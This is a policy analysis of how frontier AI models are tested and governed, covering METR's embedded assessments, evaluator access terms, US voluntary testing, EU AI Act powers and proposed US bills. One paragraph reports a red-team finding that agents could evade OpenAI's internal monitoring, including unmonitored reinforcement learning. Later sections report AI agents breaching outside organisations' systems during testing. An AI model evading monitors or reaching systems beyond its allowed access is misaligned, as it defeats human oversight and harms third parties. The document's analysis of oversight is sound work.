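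Two METR assessments show what access inside a company adds. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 using an API (the interface that software developers use), a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and probably could not fully automate AI research. In a later assessment, with much more internal information, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. API tests alone could not have produced that estimate, because it depends on how Anthropic's staff work and what they would have achieved without AI.

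Access inside a company also lets testers examine the systems around a model. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When the researchers began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards. A foreign institute could not have found this gap by testing even a perfect copy of the model.

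### The terms for outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI both now let outsiders work inside their companies, on different terms. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

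OpenAI split the work among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay its report.

Anthropic's terms look somewhat better for readers, at least for METR's reports, because OpenAI's power to redact "confidential information" might be much wider than Anthropic's. The phrase could cover nearly everything about an unreleased model. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more varied expertise. Goodfire specialises in models' internal workings and Apollo in deception, so one organisation may notice what another misses. How each company uses its powers will matter more than the wording of the terms, and both arrangements are too new to judge.

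Even a short delay could make a report much less useful. At OpenAI's recent pace, a report held back for three months might describe a model that customers no longer use. METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring described the system as it stood on 21 July and came out on 22 October, after OpenAI had released Astra. By then OpenAI had closed at least one of the gaps in that system. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as Astra.

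Readers also need to know which arrangement a report comes from, because METR works under more than one. Its summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card came from an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text, although METR signed off on the final version. Readers can't see what edits Anthropic made, if any, or whether they softened the summary.

Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, METR is a nonprofit that relies on persuasion and publicity to get developers to act on its findings. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as a threshold for automated research, and the top of METR's range is well above it. The decision was Anthropic's to make, and it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, though Mowshowitz objected.

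### A failed test under voluntary agreements

Suppose a tester finds, two weeks before a launch, that a new model can break into hospital networks and that its filters often fail to stop people from using it that way.

Under a voluntary agreement, the tester reports the results to the developer first. An American government tester would also tell other agencies. CAISI, the US testing centre, signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and updated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The public might never learn the results. Gizmodo reported doubts about whether CAISI could still publish its findings after a presidential order gave similar work to a new group. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the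 White House has shared its framework for vetting models only with selected companies. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, but a bad test result may not count as one.

The developer then decides whether to go ahead. It can fix the filters, as OpenAI did with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning, or limit who gets the dangerous ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking, but planned to offer the model's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. UK AISI can warn a company or another government, but it is a research organisation inside a government department and can't order a delay.

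The US government has been able to stop models without a new law. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a Commerce Department directive, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6. The government let some trusted American companies use Mythos again about two weeks after blocking it, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

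The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* quotes a White House official who nevertheless insisted that participation was "voluntary" and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". It also cites two unnamed people who said that the companies' lists of partners for their cyber models would now need government approval. If those sources are right, developers need something close to a licence, with no published rules for getting one. The government could act quickly on the result from our hospital-hacking model or ignore it, and outsiders would have no standard for judging that decision.

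This system mostly leaves out open-weight models. The White House told companies it planned to review only closed models, according to three people cited in giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. If the hospital-hacking model were open-weight, testers might first see it on the day everyone else could download it. If a Chinese company had built the model and kept it closed, foreign testers could study whatever the company sold abroad and warn hospitals, but only the company or the Chinese government could withhold it.

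### A failed test under EU law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also send the office a report on each such model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The office should therefore learn about the hospital test, though perhaps only around the launch.

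A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. If officials are worried, they can demand documents, and if those don't settle the matter, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts. The Act lets them request access to the model through an API or to its source code. If they find a serious risk, they can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This process could take weeks or months, and attackers could use the model in the meantime.

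The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. If launching early were worth 5% of a year's turnover to the company, or €2 billion, the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be imposed. Losing the European market could cost far more, so the power to order a model's withdrawal is probably the stronger deterrent.

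The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risk. The Commission could therefore order a Chinese developer to stop offering a dangerous open-weight model in Europe. It could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European business. The Act also does not clearly cover a model that a developer offers only outside the EU, even if hackers could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

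### Whether EU law covers tests inside companies

During tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached other organisations' systems, in some cases before anyone had bought the models. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

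The lawyers have a reasonable argument. Article 2 excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. A company that must experiment on dangerous models to make them safe might do less of this if every experiment could lead to a fine. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as planned testing outside a laboratory, which doesn't fit an agent that escapes by accident well.

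The Commission can also argue from Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if all development before sale were exempt. One way to read the two articles together is that the Act exempts models that never go on sale, but holds a developer responsible for how it developed any model that does. Under that reading, the Commission might find it easier to apply the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July breach, than to the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. A court may have to settle the matter.

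The Commission seems ready to test the lawyers' argument. It plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report of 4 December. If the lawyers win, the EU will have no power over a model until a company sells it, and the best-documented loss of control happened before that stage.

### What the American bills would change

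Three major proposals from members of Congress would replace the informal American system with legal powers, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

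| Proposal | What sets it apart | Main weakness for a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Lets the government block dangerous models without a system of advance approval for all of them | Sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer may not know what counts as failing |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | A slow or politically biased regulator could hold up safe models |
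| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

Under any of them, the new regulator could stop the hospital-hacking model if it learned of the result in time. The MONITOR Act deals with timing most directly, because the developer would have to wait for an answer. The SAFE AI Act would be better at catching dangers inside a company, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because its evaluators would already be there. Its liability rule would also give victims a claim even if no regulator had acted. But most of the measures would not apply for 18 months. If OpenAI kept up its autumn pace of a new Astra model about every 11 weeks, it would release about seven in that time.

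Approval before release is the only one of these tools that works well on open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. American developers would have to comply, but a developer in China could publish its weights without approval, and the American regulator could then do little more than tell American companies not to host or use them.

The bills would also give the US government a legal right to the early access it requested informally in September. British testers would still need the company's agreement, and probably the US government's. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring developers to give trusted allied institutes access during the American review instead of after it. British findings would then reach a regulator that could still stop the model.
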